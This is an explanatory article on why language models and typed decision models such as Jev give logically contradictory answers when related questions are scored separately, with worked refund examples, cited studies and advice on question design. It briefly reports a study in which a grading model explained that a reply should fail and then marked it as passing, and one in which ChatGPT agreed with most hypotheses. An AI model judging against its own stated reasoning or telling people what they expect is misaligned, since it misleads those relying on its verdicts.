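# Logical inconsistency among separately scored answers from language models: how to prevent, detect and repair it

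## What it means for separately scored answers to contradict each other

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a question with yes or no, or with a probability. Software often asks such a model several questions about one case. The questions form a question set if the answer to one limits the possible answers to the others. Under separate scoring, the model answers each question without seeing its other answers, so the answers can contradict each other. The model may answer yes to both a claim and its denial, or give a narrow event a higher probability than a broader event that includes it.

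Take a shop whose software runs a model over each customer's message and has it score four yes/no questions separately. For one message the model returns these (invented) probabilities:

| Question | Probability of yes |
| --- | --- |
| Is the customer asking for a refund? | 0.55 |
| Is the customer asking for a full refund? | 0.62 |
| Is the customer asking for a partial refund? | 0.30 |
| Is the customer asking for no refund? | 0.51 |

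In this example every refund request is either for the full amount or for part of it, never both.

A customer who asks for a full refund is also asking for a refund, so "full refund" cannot be more probable than "refund". Here, though, "full refund" has a probability of 0.62 and "refund" only 0.55. The probabilities for "refund" and "no refund" must sum to 1, because the customer either asks for a refund or does not, but they sum to 1.06. Every message also falls under exactly one of "full", "partial" and "none", so those probabilities must sum to 1 as well, but they sum to 1.43.

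Each of the four numbers is reasonable on its own, and the contradictions don't show which one is wrong. Lowering "refund" to 0.49 would make the first and last answers consistent, and so would lowering "no refund" to 0.45, but the first correction would favor refusing the refund and the second would favor giving it.

Most software has to act, so it turns probabilities into yes/no answers with a threshold, the probability above which an answer counts as yes. At a threshold of 0.5, the shop gets yes to "refund", yes to "full", no to "partial" and yes to "no refund", which cannot all be true. Four yes/no questions have sixteen combinations of answers, but only three are consistent here (one each for a full refund, a partial refund and no refund). If one part of the shop's software opens a claim whenever "refund" passes the threshold, and another closes the ticket whenever "no refund" does,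 the shop will do both for this message.

Moving the threshold can hide the problem. At 0.53 the answers become yes, yes, no, no, which describes a customer who wants a full refund, but the probabilities still sum to 1.43. Probabilities that fit together can also produce contradictory answers. If the model gave 0.40 to "full", 0.35 to "partial", 0.25 to "no refund" and 0.75 to "refund", the probabilities would fit together, but a threshold of 0.5 would yield a customer who wants a refund that is neither full nor partial. Yes/no answers and probabilities therefore need separate terms. Yes/no answers are consistent if they could all be true together. Probabilities are coherent if they fit at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes.

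### The relations between questions

A relation is a logical link between questions. Each relation has one rule for yes/no answers and another for probabilities. In the table below, A and B stand for claims, and P(A) stands for the probability of A.

| Relation | Example | Rule for yes/no answers | Rule for probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalence: A and B are true in the same cases | "refund"; "full or partial refund" | Same answer to both | P(A) = P(B) |
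| Complement: B is the denial of A | "refund"; "no refund" | Exactly one yes | P(A) + P(B) = 1 |
| Implication: if A is true, B must be | "full refund"; "refund" | Never yes to A and no to B | P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| Partition: exactly one of several claims is true | "full"; "partial"; "none" | Exactly one yes | The probabilities sum to 1 |
| Conjunction: a claim that A and B both hold | "wants a full refund and is angry" | Yes exactly when A and B both get yes | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
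| Conditional: A, given that B is true | "given a refund request, is it for the full amount?" | If B gets yes, "A given B" and "A and B" get the same answer; if B gets no, "A and B" gets no and the conditional question lapses | P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B) |

The conditional rule also shows that the refund numbers contradict each other. Since a full refund is a kind of refund, its probability should equal the probability of a refund times the probability that a requested refund is full. That last probability would have to be 0.62 divided by 0.55, or about 1.13, which is impossible because no probability exceeds 1.

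A rule applies only where the relation it assumes holds. If the shop's customers could also ask for store credit, and the shop counted that as a refund, "full" and "partial" would no longer cover every refund request. The score for "refund" could then exceed the sum of the other two scores without contradiction.

### Where question sets arise

Sets of logically related questions are easy to find in forecasting. For example, a cut in interest rates by June implies a cut by December, so the probability given for December should be at least as high as the one for June, and anyone who asks for both can check this before either date. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) cites earlier work that used such relations to find errors in forecasts without knowing the outcomes.

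The criteria in a rubric, a list used to judge a piece of work, can also be logically linked. For example, a rubric for medical answers may ask whether the answer names the right drug and whether it gives the right dose of that drug. Scoring yes on the dose and no on the drug would be a contradiction, because an answer can't give the right dose of a drug it doesn't name.

In text labelling, broad categories contain narrower ones. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) uses three collections of questions and requests with two levels of labels to check whether the probability of a broad category equals the sum of the probabilities of its narrow labels. The two differ in the shop example, where "full" and "partial" sum to 0.92 but "refund" has 0.55. There can be too many answers to compare by eye. Amir Rafe and Subasish Das collected 2.4 million when they turned police crash narratives into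 probabilities for crash variables.

In routing, software decides what should happen next to a message, a file or a command. It has to make many small decisions quickly and cheaply, and a new kind of model has specialised in them since September 2026.

### Decision models

A decision model returns probabilities over permitted answers to typed questions and writes no text. TypeSafe AI released Jev, the first such model to attract wide notice, in mid-September 2026. *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, by the company's founder (Almeida, 2026), describes a model that takes unstructured data such as text and returns values whose structure the programmer has defined, along with "calibrated probabilities and confidence scores". TypeSafe named the class "System One" models, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking.

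Jev accepts yes/no, choice and score questions. *What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer from the independent benchmarking site Jevals, describes them with recorded examples. A yes/no question (called "noul" in the interface, short for Bernoulli) returns the probability of yes. A choice question returns a probability for each of up to 255 options, along with the most probable option. A score question places the case on an ordered scale of two to ten levels. It returns a probability for each level and the expected level, which is the average of the level numbers weighted by their probabilities. For example, one restaurant review received a probability of 0.69 for level 1 ("mixed") and 0.31 for level 2 ("positive"), so its score was 1.31.

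Competitors to Jev appeared within weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Jev-like decision models are flooding the AI market* lists products from Microsoft, OpenAI, Cloudflare, Perplexity and Amazon, and many open-source projects. OpenAI's version, the Decisions API, has the same three types and calls the yes/no type a "predicate". It left public beta on October 22, and a single request can now carry up to 400 questions, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026). Jev still led in November, when *OmniDecisionBench* (2026) ranked the newer version 1.14 first among the models it compared on both choice and yes/no questions. Most research on coherence concerns version 1.13.

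A model can answer questions separately even when they are sent in one request. Jevals states that Jev answers each question without access to its answers to the others, and *Prism-1* (2026) verified that Jev and a competitor, Mercury Decide, both answer the questions in a request independently. So the shop could put its four refund questions in one request, and they would still be scored separately.

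*SO-Arena* (2026) defines an instance as the supplied information, a question and a set of admissible outcomes. The model returns probabilities over those outcomes that are never negative and always sum to 1, but this condition applies only within a single question. If the shop asks one choice question with the options "full", "partial" and "none", the three probabilities must sum to 1, whereas if it asks a separate yes/no question about each option, the three probabilities of "yes" don't have to.

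Li and colleagues measured the difference on Jev using 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. Some items asked whether one sentence follows from another, conflicts with it, or does neither, and others asked what a medical abstract implies for a research question. Each item had ten questions: for each label, whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies, plus one choice question over all three labels. Every question repeated the definitions and the statement that exactly one label applies, so the logical relations between the answers followed from the wording alone. Jev's choice probabilities always summed to 1. Its three yes/no probabilities for whether each label applies summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. In 31 of 480 pairs, Jev gave more than 0.5 to both a label and its denial,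 as with "refund" and "no refund" in the shop example.

According to TypeSafe's documentation, as Li and colleagues report it, answers to separately asked questions need not satisfy such identities, and a choice answer is relative to its options while a yes/no answer is absolute. Some disagreement between the two formats is therefore legitimate when the options leave something out. For example, if a message is about a late parcel and the only options are "full refund" and "partial refund", the choice scores must still add up to 1, but the two yes/no scores can both be near 0. Disagreement was not legitimate in the test by Li and colleagues because the labels covered every case.

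### Yes/no answers, probabilities and confidence scores

A yes/no answer carries the least information and a probability carries more, but a chat model's probability depends on how it is obtained. A researcher can read off the probability that the model assigns to "yes" as the next word, or ask the model to write a number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a third method, which is to ask the same question 100 times and count the yeses, so that 70 yeses suggest a probability of 0.7. These methods can disagree, so the phrase "the model's probability" means little unless the method is named. Li and colleagues tested the first two methods on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, using the same 480 pairs of a claim and its denial. The model rejected both claim and denial in 196 pairs and accepted both in 4 when judged by next-word probabilities, but rejected both in 10 pairs and accepted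 both in 47 when judged by written numbers.

A confidence score is a number attached to an answer, and it is the probability of a claim only if its definition makes it one. Jev's is not. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, give the formula for a choice question with *n* options, where *p* is the probability of the most probable option:

confidence = (*n* × *p* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

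Confidence is 0 for an even split and 1 for certainty. With two options the formula reduces to 2*p* − 1, so a 0.55 to 0.45 split has a confidence of only 0.10. Only the top option's probability counts, so probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give the same confidence as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Score questions use a different formula, in which probability on a distant level lowers confidence more than the same probability on a neighbouring one.

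OpenAI's service also separates the two numbers. In an example in *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026), a customer complains of a double charge, and the billing department gets a probability of 0.95 with a confidence of 0.93. (Jev's formula would give 0.93 as well, if there were four departments to choose from.)

The rules in the table of relations do not apply to scores like these. Suppose the shop asked about "refund" and "no refund" as separate two-option choice questions and got probabilities of yes of 0.55 and 0.45, which are coherent. Both answers would have a confidence of 0.10. A programmer who expected the confidence scores of a claim and its denial to sum to 1 would get 0.20 and wrongly report a contradiction.

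A single answer can also contradict itself, as when a chat model writes "no" but puts the probability of yes at 0.7. Jev's choice questions exclude this, because the selected option is by definition the one with the highest probability, but software can introduce the contradiction by mislabeling a probability. For example, for a ticket about failed payouts, Jevals displays Jev's answer to "Is the customer asking for a refund?" as "no 0.93", next to a probability of yes of 0.07. If software records the 0.93 as the probability of yes, the recorded answer contradicts itself even though Jev's original answer did not. A "no" with 0.7 beside it is therefore a contradiction only if the 0.7 is the probability of yes.

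### Accuracy, calibration and stability

People often run consistency together with other virtues that a set of answers may have or lack independently.

Answers are accurate if they match the facts. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is false, but a consistent set of answers may contain more errors than a contradictory one. If the customer wants only part of the money back, the consistent answers from the 0.53 threshold (a refund, and a full one) get two of the four questions wrong. If the customer wants all of it back, the contradictory answers from the 0.5 threshold get one wrong.

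Probabilities are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that about 70% of all the claims given 0.7 turn out true. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives the example of an overconfident model that is right 60% of the time when it reports 90%. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, as Imperatrice and colleagues stress, and guarantees nothing about any one of them, so calibrated answers can still be incoherent. For example, a model might score 100 messages, 50 of which ask for a refund. It gives "refund" 0.5 every time, which is calibrated. It gives "no refund" 0.9 on 50 messages, 45 of which don't ask for a refund, and 0.1 on the other 50, 5 of which don't. Those probabilities are also calibrated. Yet the two probabilities for each message sum to either 1.4 or 0.6, when they should sum to 1.

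Something similar can escape the usual tests of real models. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) covers 37 datasets, from routing to moderation and rubric scoring, and finds Jev's choice probabilities well calibrated. Li and colleagues point out that a report on choice questions could not reveal the excess they found in the yes/no answers, because choice probabilities sum to 1 by construction. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) uses a stricter check than counting outcomes. It puts true/false questions to Jev in all three formats, using questions whose exact probability is known by construction.

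Scores can easily be coherent without being informative. Li and colleagues observe that a system giving each of three labels 1/3 and each label's denial 2/3 would pass all their checks and convey nothing about the case.

Answers are stable if the same question gets the same answer again, and decision models' answers are nearly stable. *Prism-1* found that when identical copies of a choice question were sent in one request, the selected answer changed in 1.3% of cases for Jev and 0.7% for Mercury Decide. Such noise causes some incoherence, since the probabilities of a claim and its denial will rarely sum to exactly 1 if each is slightly noisy. Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice and estimated that noise alone would produce a violation of 0.013 for a claim and its denial. The violation they observed averaged 0.064, about five times as much.

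A model can give the same answer every time and still make a logical error. Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev whether it is more probable that a person holds a certain occupation, or that the person holds it and also belongs to an activist group. Under the conjunction rule, the second can't be more probable than the first. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses to the classic version of this puzzle, which psychologists have used since the 1980s, but wrongly in all 500 responses to a reworded version, with an average confidence of about 0.95. Of a further 15,000 responses to 30 such tasks, 54% broke the rule.

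## Why separate scoring allows contradictions

When a model scores questions separately, its answer to question *q* about case *c* is *f*(*c*, *q*), where *f* stands for everything the model does between input and output. For the shop's message, the model computes *f*(message, "refund") and *f*(message, "no refund") in separate runs. The two results should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.06. No step has both numbers, so none can compare or correct them.

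A choice question's probabilities sum to 1 because they are computed together. The usual method gives each option a raw score, turns the scores into positive numbers and divides each by their total. The division makes the probabilities sum to 1 even if the model has badly misread the message. But it covers only one question, so it can't ensure that the probabilities of "refund" and "no refund" sum to 1 when the shop asks about them separately.

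Routine output checks also test each answer separately, so they can't catch the shop's contradictions. For example, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of Jev-style models, accepts a choice answer only if its probabilities cover exactly the permitted options, they sum to 1 within 0.001, and the selected option has the highest probability.

But contradictions are not inevitable. True probabilities are coherent, so a model that got every probability right would be coherent without any step to enforce it. Some training pushes models toward accurate probabilities. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a way to train decision models with strictly proper scoring rules, which give a model its best average score only when it reports the true probability. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which OpenAI's GPT-5 gave claims and their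 denials probabilities that summed almost exactly to 1. But this coherence is a by-product of good answers, and a model that shows it on one message can still be incoherent on the next.

### Questions sent in one request

A programmer can keep questions apart in a chat model by asking each in a new conversation, but usually sends a decision model many questions in one request. The *Prism-1* test showed that Jev still answers them independently. Jev's maker, TypeSafe AI, likewise states in the *Introduction* to its documentation that Jev evaluates every question "in parallel and in isolation against the same state", the state being the information supplied about the case. TypeSafe AI's *Jev*, the release note for version 1.14, lists image input, longer contexts and a new question type, but no change to this behavior.

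The documentation stresses that, because each question is scored in isolation, adding questions to a request does not make the other answers worse. A badly worded question can spoil only its own answer. However, the model also can't use a good answer to one question to improve its answers to the others.

Hume (2026), in *Jev’s Architecture Unmasked*, reached a similar conclusion by sending Jev 10,000 requests and measuring, among other things, how response times changed with the length of the input. He proposes that Jev processes the state once and then runs each question in its own branch, which can draw on the state but not on the other branches. TypeSafe has not published the design, so this is an inference. It would explain why sending questions together is cheap. One request with fifty questions about a long incident report would process the report once instead of fifty times, but would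 still answer each question separately.

Other decision models may treat questions differently from Jev, because each developer can choose whether to isolate them. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions a community index that tracks more than 170 such models. Mynavi News reports that OpenAI's Decisions API lets several questions share one input, such as a product photo that the model checks for damage and also assigns to a category. But a model can still answer questions in isolation when they share an input, so a programmer needs an explicit statement from the developer or a test to find out whether it does.

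Following TypeSafe AI's advice for using these models also produces question sets. It recommends that programmers split a broad question into narrow ones and combine the answers in code. For example, instead of asking for a rating of a startup pitch, they should ask about market size, technical feasibility and differentiation. Those three judgments can't contradict each other, because each can vary independently of the others. But a programmer who splits "what does this customer want?" the same way may well end up with the shop's four refund questions, whose answers can contradict each other.

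### Wording and negation

A model's answer depends on how a question is worded, so two logically equivalent questions can get different answers. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven chat models a personality questionnaire of 120 statements, each with five possible answers from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". They asked each question in isolation, with the models' randomness set to the minimum. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash each repeated their answer to every statement across three identical runs. But when the researchers used three wordings of each statement with the same meaning, Claude gave all three the same answer for only 28% of the statements, and Gemini for 58%. Rewording alone therefore made both models break the equivalence rule.

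Negating a question is a harder test of consistency than paraphrasing it, because the model's answer has to flip. In *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, Ahn and Yin (2025) tested this by giving chat models problems with several candidate answers and asking for the correct ones and the incorrect ones in separate prompts. One problem asked for the largest whole number *n* for which 101 × *n*² is at most 10,000, with the options 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. Asked for the correct answers, GPT-4 gave 9, which is right. Asked for the incorrect ones, it gave 9 again, along with 10 and 11, but left out 7 and 8, which it had not listed as correct either.

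To score such cases, Ahn and Yin compare the options that the model called correct with the options left over after it named the incorrect ones. Their measure is

inconsistency = 1 − 2 × (options in both sets) / (size of first set + size of second set)

The inconsistency is 0 if the sets match and 1 if they share nothing, so it is 1 for the example's sets, {9} and {7, 8}. Over three collections of problems, from school mathematics to equations in scientific papers, the average ranged from 0.40 for GPT-4 to 0.80 for the small Llama 3 model. These averages measure how much the sets differ, not the share of questions answered inconsistently. For the weaker models, they also partly reflect failures other than logical inconsistency, because the measure penalises a model that returns nothing usable to both prompts. All six models date from 2023 and 2024, and the GPT-5 result suggests that newer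 ones can do much better.

Negation seems to be part of the cause. Across the six models, inconsistency correlated at 0.67 with the error rate on a reading test about negation, although six models is a small sample. More direct evidence is that GPT-4's inconsistency on the school problems fell when the prompt explained that incorrect options are the options other than the correct ones.

In their test, Li and colleagues worded half of the denials without "not" by asking whether one of the other two labels applies. Based on its next-word probabilities, Qwen3.8-27B underestimated the probability of the denial with both wordings, so the word "not" can't be the only cause.

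In Jev's yes/no answers, by contrast, the excess came from the plain claims, which averaged 0.38 where coherence requires 1/3. Its average for the denials works out at about 0.67, almost exactly the required 2/3. Li and colleagues also cite a community audit in which negation disturbed Jev's answers on topic classification by only 0.016, no more than a paraphrase did. The bad answer is therefore not always the one to the negated question.

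### A preference for yes or for no

A model that tends to answer yes whatever the question will accept both a claim and its denial, and a model that tends to answer no will reject both. Either tendency causes little inconsistency between questions that mean the same thing, because it pushes both answers in the same direction.

An appendix to the study by Sandhan and colleagues shows this pattern. They picked 38 pairs of statements with similar meanings, such as "You take charge" and "You try to lead others", and 73 pairs with opposite meanings, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". The models were consistent on the similar pairs but less so on the opposite ones. Poor handling of negation or a preference for one end of the scale could explain this. The result is weaker evidence of logical error than the prompt-reverse test, because the statements are not strict opposites.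 A person can distrust people in general and still believe most of what they say.

One study appears to be strong evidence that the preference is for yes, as chatbots' reputation for being too agreeable might suggest. Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and three colleagues took 719 hypotheses from papers in business journals and asked ChatGPT whether research supported each one, SciTechDaily reports. ChatGPT was right 76.5% of the time in 2024 and 80% in 2025, when the team repeated the test with a newer model. But it recognised false statements only 16.4% of the time. For overall accuracy to reach 80% despite that figure, at least 76% of the hypotheses must have been true, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored at least 76%.

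Even so, the result doesn't prove that ChatGPT is biased toward answering yes. Researchers write hypotheses to be plausible, and ChatGPT may have answered yes to the false ones because they were plausible. To tell the two explanations apart, the team would also have had to ask about the negation of each hypothesis.

Studies that vary the form of the question have found different biases. People who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever the question proposes, which psychologists call acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models for this habit and found that, in English, they leaned toward "no" instead, whether asked if they agreed or if they disagreed that a sentence was a definition. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly toward "yes" and others strongly toward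 "no".

Decision models vary in the same way. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tested whether they could tell correct summaries of a log from outdated ones. One model accepted every summary. Another, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, rejected 98% of the outdated summaries and 98% of the correct ones.

Models can favor other words too. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) found models that answered "before" more often than "after" when asked about the order of events. A model contradicts itself if it says that event A came before event B and then, when the question swaps the events, that B came before A, even though neither question contains a negation.

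### Different evidence for each question

So far every question in a set has concerned the same case, but some systems look up further information for each question. The model then computes *f*(*c* + *e*₁, *q*₁) for the first question and *f*(*c* + *e*₂, *q*₂) for the second, where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are what the two searches found. Even a perfectly coherent model can give contradictory answers when *e*₁ and *e*₂ differ.

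Suppose the shop's software searches the customer's old emails before each question. For "refund" it finds Monday's email, in which the customer demands the money back. For "no refund" it finds Wednesday's, in which the customer withdraws the demand. The model can then reasonably answer yes to both questions, because it saw a different email each time. Parallel (2026) already sells a decision service that answers from the live web and attaches a citation to every decision. A user who gets contradictory answers from such a service can compare the citations.

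A chat model can similarly contradict itself when answering from memory. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* reports that one of the main reasons for the contradictions it found was that models gave different dates for the same event.

Jev does not search, and all the questions in one request share one state, so this cause is absent unless the programmer reintroduces it. Irrelevant material lowers Jev's accuracy, according to Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*, so a careful programmer may trim the state differently for each question and accidentally reintroduce the cause.

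### Variation between runs

A chat model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on another run. Cicek and his colleagues used an identical prompt to ask ChatGPT ten times whether each hypothesis was true, and the answers were consistent in only about 73% of cases. For several hypotheses, it answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

Variation of this kind alone can produce contradictions. Suppose a chat model answers yes to "refund" on 55% of runs and yes to "no refund" on 45%. These shares are coherent as probabilities. But if the shop asks each question once, and the two runs are independent, the model will answer yes to both 24.75% of the time (0.55 × 0.45) and no to both another 24.75%, so its answers will contradict each other on about half of such messages.

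Random variation and systematic error respond differently to repetition. The probability that a model gives on one run can be written as

stated probability = true probability + systematic error + random error

If the random errors of different runs are independent, averaging over *n* runs divides their typical size by the square root of *n*, so 100 runs reduce it to a tenth. Averaging does not reduce the systematic error. In the example above, more runs would bring the observed shares closer to 55% and 45%, and the contradiction would shrink. But if the shop's original scores of 0.55 and 0.51 are already averages over many runs, their sum will stay close to 1.06 with more runs.

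Most of the inconsistency described above is systematic. Ahn and Yin ran their prompts five times, and the standard deviation of each model's inconsistency score was below 0.01, compared with scores of 0.40 to 0.80. Claude 3.5 Haiku did not vary between identical runs, yet rewording changed most of its answers. Jev also varies far too little between repeated runs to explain its incoherence.

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) draws the same distinction for accuracy. Reordering the options made substantially more of the models' initially correct answers wrong than repeating the question unchanged did. Voting corrected few of these errors for Jev, and when every vote is wrong in the same way, their agreement does not reveal the error.

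### How thresholds create contradictions

All the causes so far make the answers wrong or unsteady. A threshold can produce contradictions even when the probabilities are coherent, and not only in partitions like the shop's. The usual threshold is 0.5, and *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* uses it to turn Jev-style probabilities into decisions.

Suppose the shop asks whether the customer wants a full refund (A), whether the customer is angry (B), and whether both are true. The model returns P(A) = 0.7, P(B) = 0.7 and P(A and B) = 0.4. These probabilities are consistent: both claims are true with probability 0.4, only A with 0.3, and only B with 0.3. But at a threshold of 0.5, the answers are yes to A, yes to B and no to "A and B", which is a contradiction.

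Partitions fail in the opposite way. In the earlier example, "full" scored 0.40, "partial" 0.35 and "no refund" 0.25, so all three answers are no, even though exactly one option must be true.

The model has made no mistake in either case. If the three probabilities are right, answering no to all three questions, as the threshold does here, always gives exactly one error. Answering yes to "full" alone would give no errors with probability 0.40 and two errors with probability 0.60, or 1.2 on average. Applying the threshold to each question separately therefore minimises the expected number of wrong answers.

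Applying a threshold to coherent probabilities preserves some logical relations. If A implies B, B is at least as probable as A, so B passes any threshold that A passes. A claim and its denial can't both be above 0.5. So when Jev gave more than 0.5 to both a label and its denial, the contradiction came from incoherent probabilities, not from the threshold.

Raising the threshold doesn't prevent contradictions. At a threshold of 0.85, probabilities of 0.7 for "refund" and 0.3 for "no refund" both become "no". The two answers contradict each other if the software treats "no" as "false", but not if it treats it as "not sure enough". Conjunctions can cause contradictions at any threshold below 1, because two claims can each just pass while their conjunction falls short.

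The lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961, is an extreme version of this. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a probability of 0.999 of losing. Someone who believes every claim with a probability above 0.99 will believe that each ticket will lose, and also that one of them will win. The same contradiction arises at any threshold below 1 if the lottery has enough tickets.

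### How the risk grows with the set

If each answer has a 90% chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance that five answers are all correct is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of answers.

| Questions in the set | All right, if each is right 90% of the time | All right, if each is right 99% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
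| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% |

OpenAI's service accepts 400 questions in one request. If each answer were right 99% of the time, all 400 would be right in only 1.8% of requests.

However, an error doesn't always produce a contradiction, and how often it does depends on the relations between the questions. If a customer wants a full refund, only two wrong sets of answers to the shop's four questions are consistent. One describes a partial refund and requires two particular errors, and the other describes no refund and requires three. If each answer is independently right 90% of the time, 34.4% of sets contain an error and 33.5% contain a contradiction, so checking for contradictions would reveal nearly every faulty set.

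Suppose a model forecasts whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June, by September and by December. If the cut comes in October, the right answers are no, no and yes. The answers are still consistent if the only error is a yes for September or a no for December. In this example, 27.1% of sets contain an error but only 10% contain a contradiction. The answers to five logically unrelated questions could all be wrong without contradicting each other.

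Measurements agree with the arithmetic. When Ahn and Yin gave GPT-4 problems with two to five candidate answers, its inconsistency tended to rise with the number of candidates.

In a very large partition, even the lowest possible scores can add up to more than 1. Li and colleagues cite Rafe and Das, who found that Jev's probabilities come in steps of 0.01 and never reached 0 in their crash data. If 0.01 is the lowest probability Jev gives, then separate yes/no questions about 150 labels, exactly one of which applies, will produce probabilities that sum to at least 1.5.

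Real errors are seldom independent, because the answers come from one model reading one message. If five answers are each right 90% of the time, the chance that all five are right can range from 50%, when no two errors occur together, to 90%, when all errors occur together. The 59% figure assumes independent errors, so it is only a reference point for the performance of any particular system.

Correlation between errors also raises or lowers the number that show up as contradictions, depending on what the errors have in common. If a model misreads one message in ten, taking a demand for a full refund as a demand for a partial one, and otherwise answers correctly, it gets "full" and "partial" wrong on the same messages and its answers never contradict each other. A model that leans toward yes also makes correlated errors, but it raises the scores of both "refund" and "no refund", so its errors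 tend to show up as contradictions.

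## Writing questions that leave less room for contradiction

Only three of the sixteen possible sets of answers to the shop's four yes/no questions are consistent. A single multiple-choice question with the options "full", "partial" and "none" allows only those three, so the person who writes the questions can remove most of the shop's problem before a model reads any message. To do this, the writer lists the claims and their relations, drops every question whose answer follows from the others, merges the remaining questions into choices or scales, and words them so that the intended relations hold.

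### Listing the claims and their relations

One way to find relations is to take the claims in pairs and check which combinations of true and false are impossible. A customer can't get a full refund without getting a refund, so "full refund" implies "refund". The shop's four claims make six pairs, and twenty claims would make 190.

If you consider claims only in pairs, you can miss a relation among three or more of them. The shop's claims, taken in pairs, allow for a customer who wants a refund that is neither full nor partial, although the shop has no such customers. It is safer to list the possible cases and the right answer to every question in each.

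| What the customer wants | "Refund" | "Full refund" | "Partial refund" | "No refund" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All the money back | yes | yes | no | no |
| Some of the money back | yes | no | yes | no |
| No money back | no | no | no | yes |

The "full refund" column has a yes only where the "refund" column does, so "full refund" implies "refund". Every row has exactly one yes in the last three columns, so those three claims form a partition.

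For a long list, a language model can propose relations and a person can check them. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *RESEARCHRUBRICS* that, in the similar task of rubric writing, people who only verify a model's criteria may anchor on them. For that reason, human experts wrote and reviewed all 2,593 criteria in their benchmark. How much anchoring matters for relations is unknown, but the person can guard against it by listing the possible cases before reading the model's proposals. The person can also ask the model for a message that would break a proposed relation. For "every refund is full or partial", the model might write a message from a customer who wants store credit.

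### Dropping questions whose answers follow from others

The shop can compute two of its four answers:

P(refund) = P(full) + P(partial)

P(no refund) = 1 − P(refund)

The first line is valid only because no customer wants both a full and a partial refund.

Negated questions are the best ones to drop, because some models misread them. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) reports that four decision models that anyone can download and inspect were all insensitive to negation in yes/no questions. Jev handled negation better in the test by Li and colleagues, but subtracting the positive question's score from 1 works with any model.

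Chat models that grade other models' answers have the same trouble. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that these graders often fail to change their verdict when a criterion is reversed. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, describe a criterion for medical chatbots under which a reply passes only if it does not ask the user for more information. Two of the five models on their panel passed a reply that consisted entirely of requests for information. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly explained that the reply should fail and then marked the criterion as met. It would be safer to give the grader the question "Does the reply ask the user for more information?" and have the software reverse the answer.

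Professional tests also contain redundant questions. In *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API*, the email security company Abnormal AI asks each model up to three questions about an email: whether it is an attack; whether it is an attack, spam, graymail (roughly, unwanted newsletters) or safe; and, if it is an attack, which of five types it is. The second answer determines the first, yet a model can answer "no" to the first question and "attack" to the second. A single question with eight options (the five attack types, spam, graymail and safe) could replace all three. The probability of an attack would then be the sum of the probabilities of the five attack types. If that sum were 0.60 and phishing had 0.30, the probability that an attack is phishing would be 0.30 / 0.60, or 0.5.

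Dropping questions does not always remove the contradictions. The questions "refund" and "full refund" are enough to tell the shop's three cases apart, but a model can still answer no to the first and yes to the second.

### Asking one question in place of several

The shop can avoid that by asking "How much of the money does the customer want back?" with the options "all", "some" and "none". Suppose the model returns 0.48, 0.20 and 0.32 for these options. The shop can use these numbers directly for "full", "partial" and "no refund", and add the first two to get 0.68 for "refund". Answers derived this way are always consistent with each other, though not necessarily right.

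The software still has to turn these numbers into actions consistently. Suppose another message gets 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40. The most probable option is "none", but the first two probabilities add up to a 0.60 chance of a refund request. If one part of the shop's software acts on the top option and another on the sum, the shop will again open a claim and close the ticket at the same time. To avoid this, the software can use the sum to decide once whether there is a refund request and, if there is one, choose the more probable of "all" and "some". The shop should set a new threshold for that decision rather than reuse one from a yes/no question, because yes/no and choice questions can yield different probabilities for the same claim.

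The wording of a choice question can make its options mutually exclusive. *GLiDE* (2026), which describes a decision model trained to imitate slower reasoning models, gives the example of a parcel that arrived damaged. The question is what the agent should do next, and the scores are 0.64 for "refund", 0.21 for "replace", 0.11 for "escalate" and 0.04 for "ask for more information". Without the word "next", two options could be right, because an agent might well ask for more information and then give a refund.

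Chat models can answer choice questions too, but they need stricter instructions. The prompt in *General Decision Models* (2026) requires them to list every option exactly once, including those with a probability of 0. The software should also check the total, because a chat model writes the probabilities one after another and they may not sum to 1.

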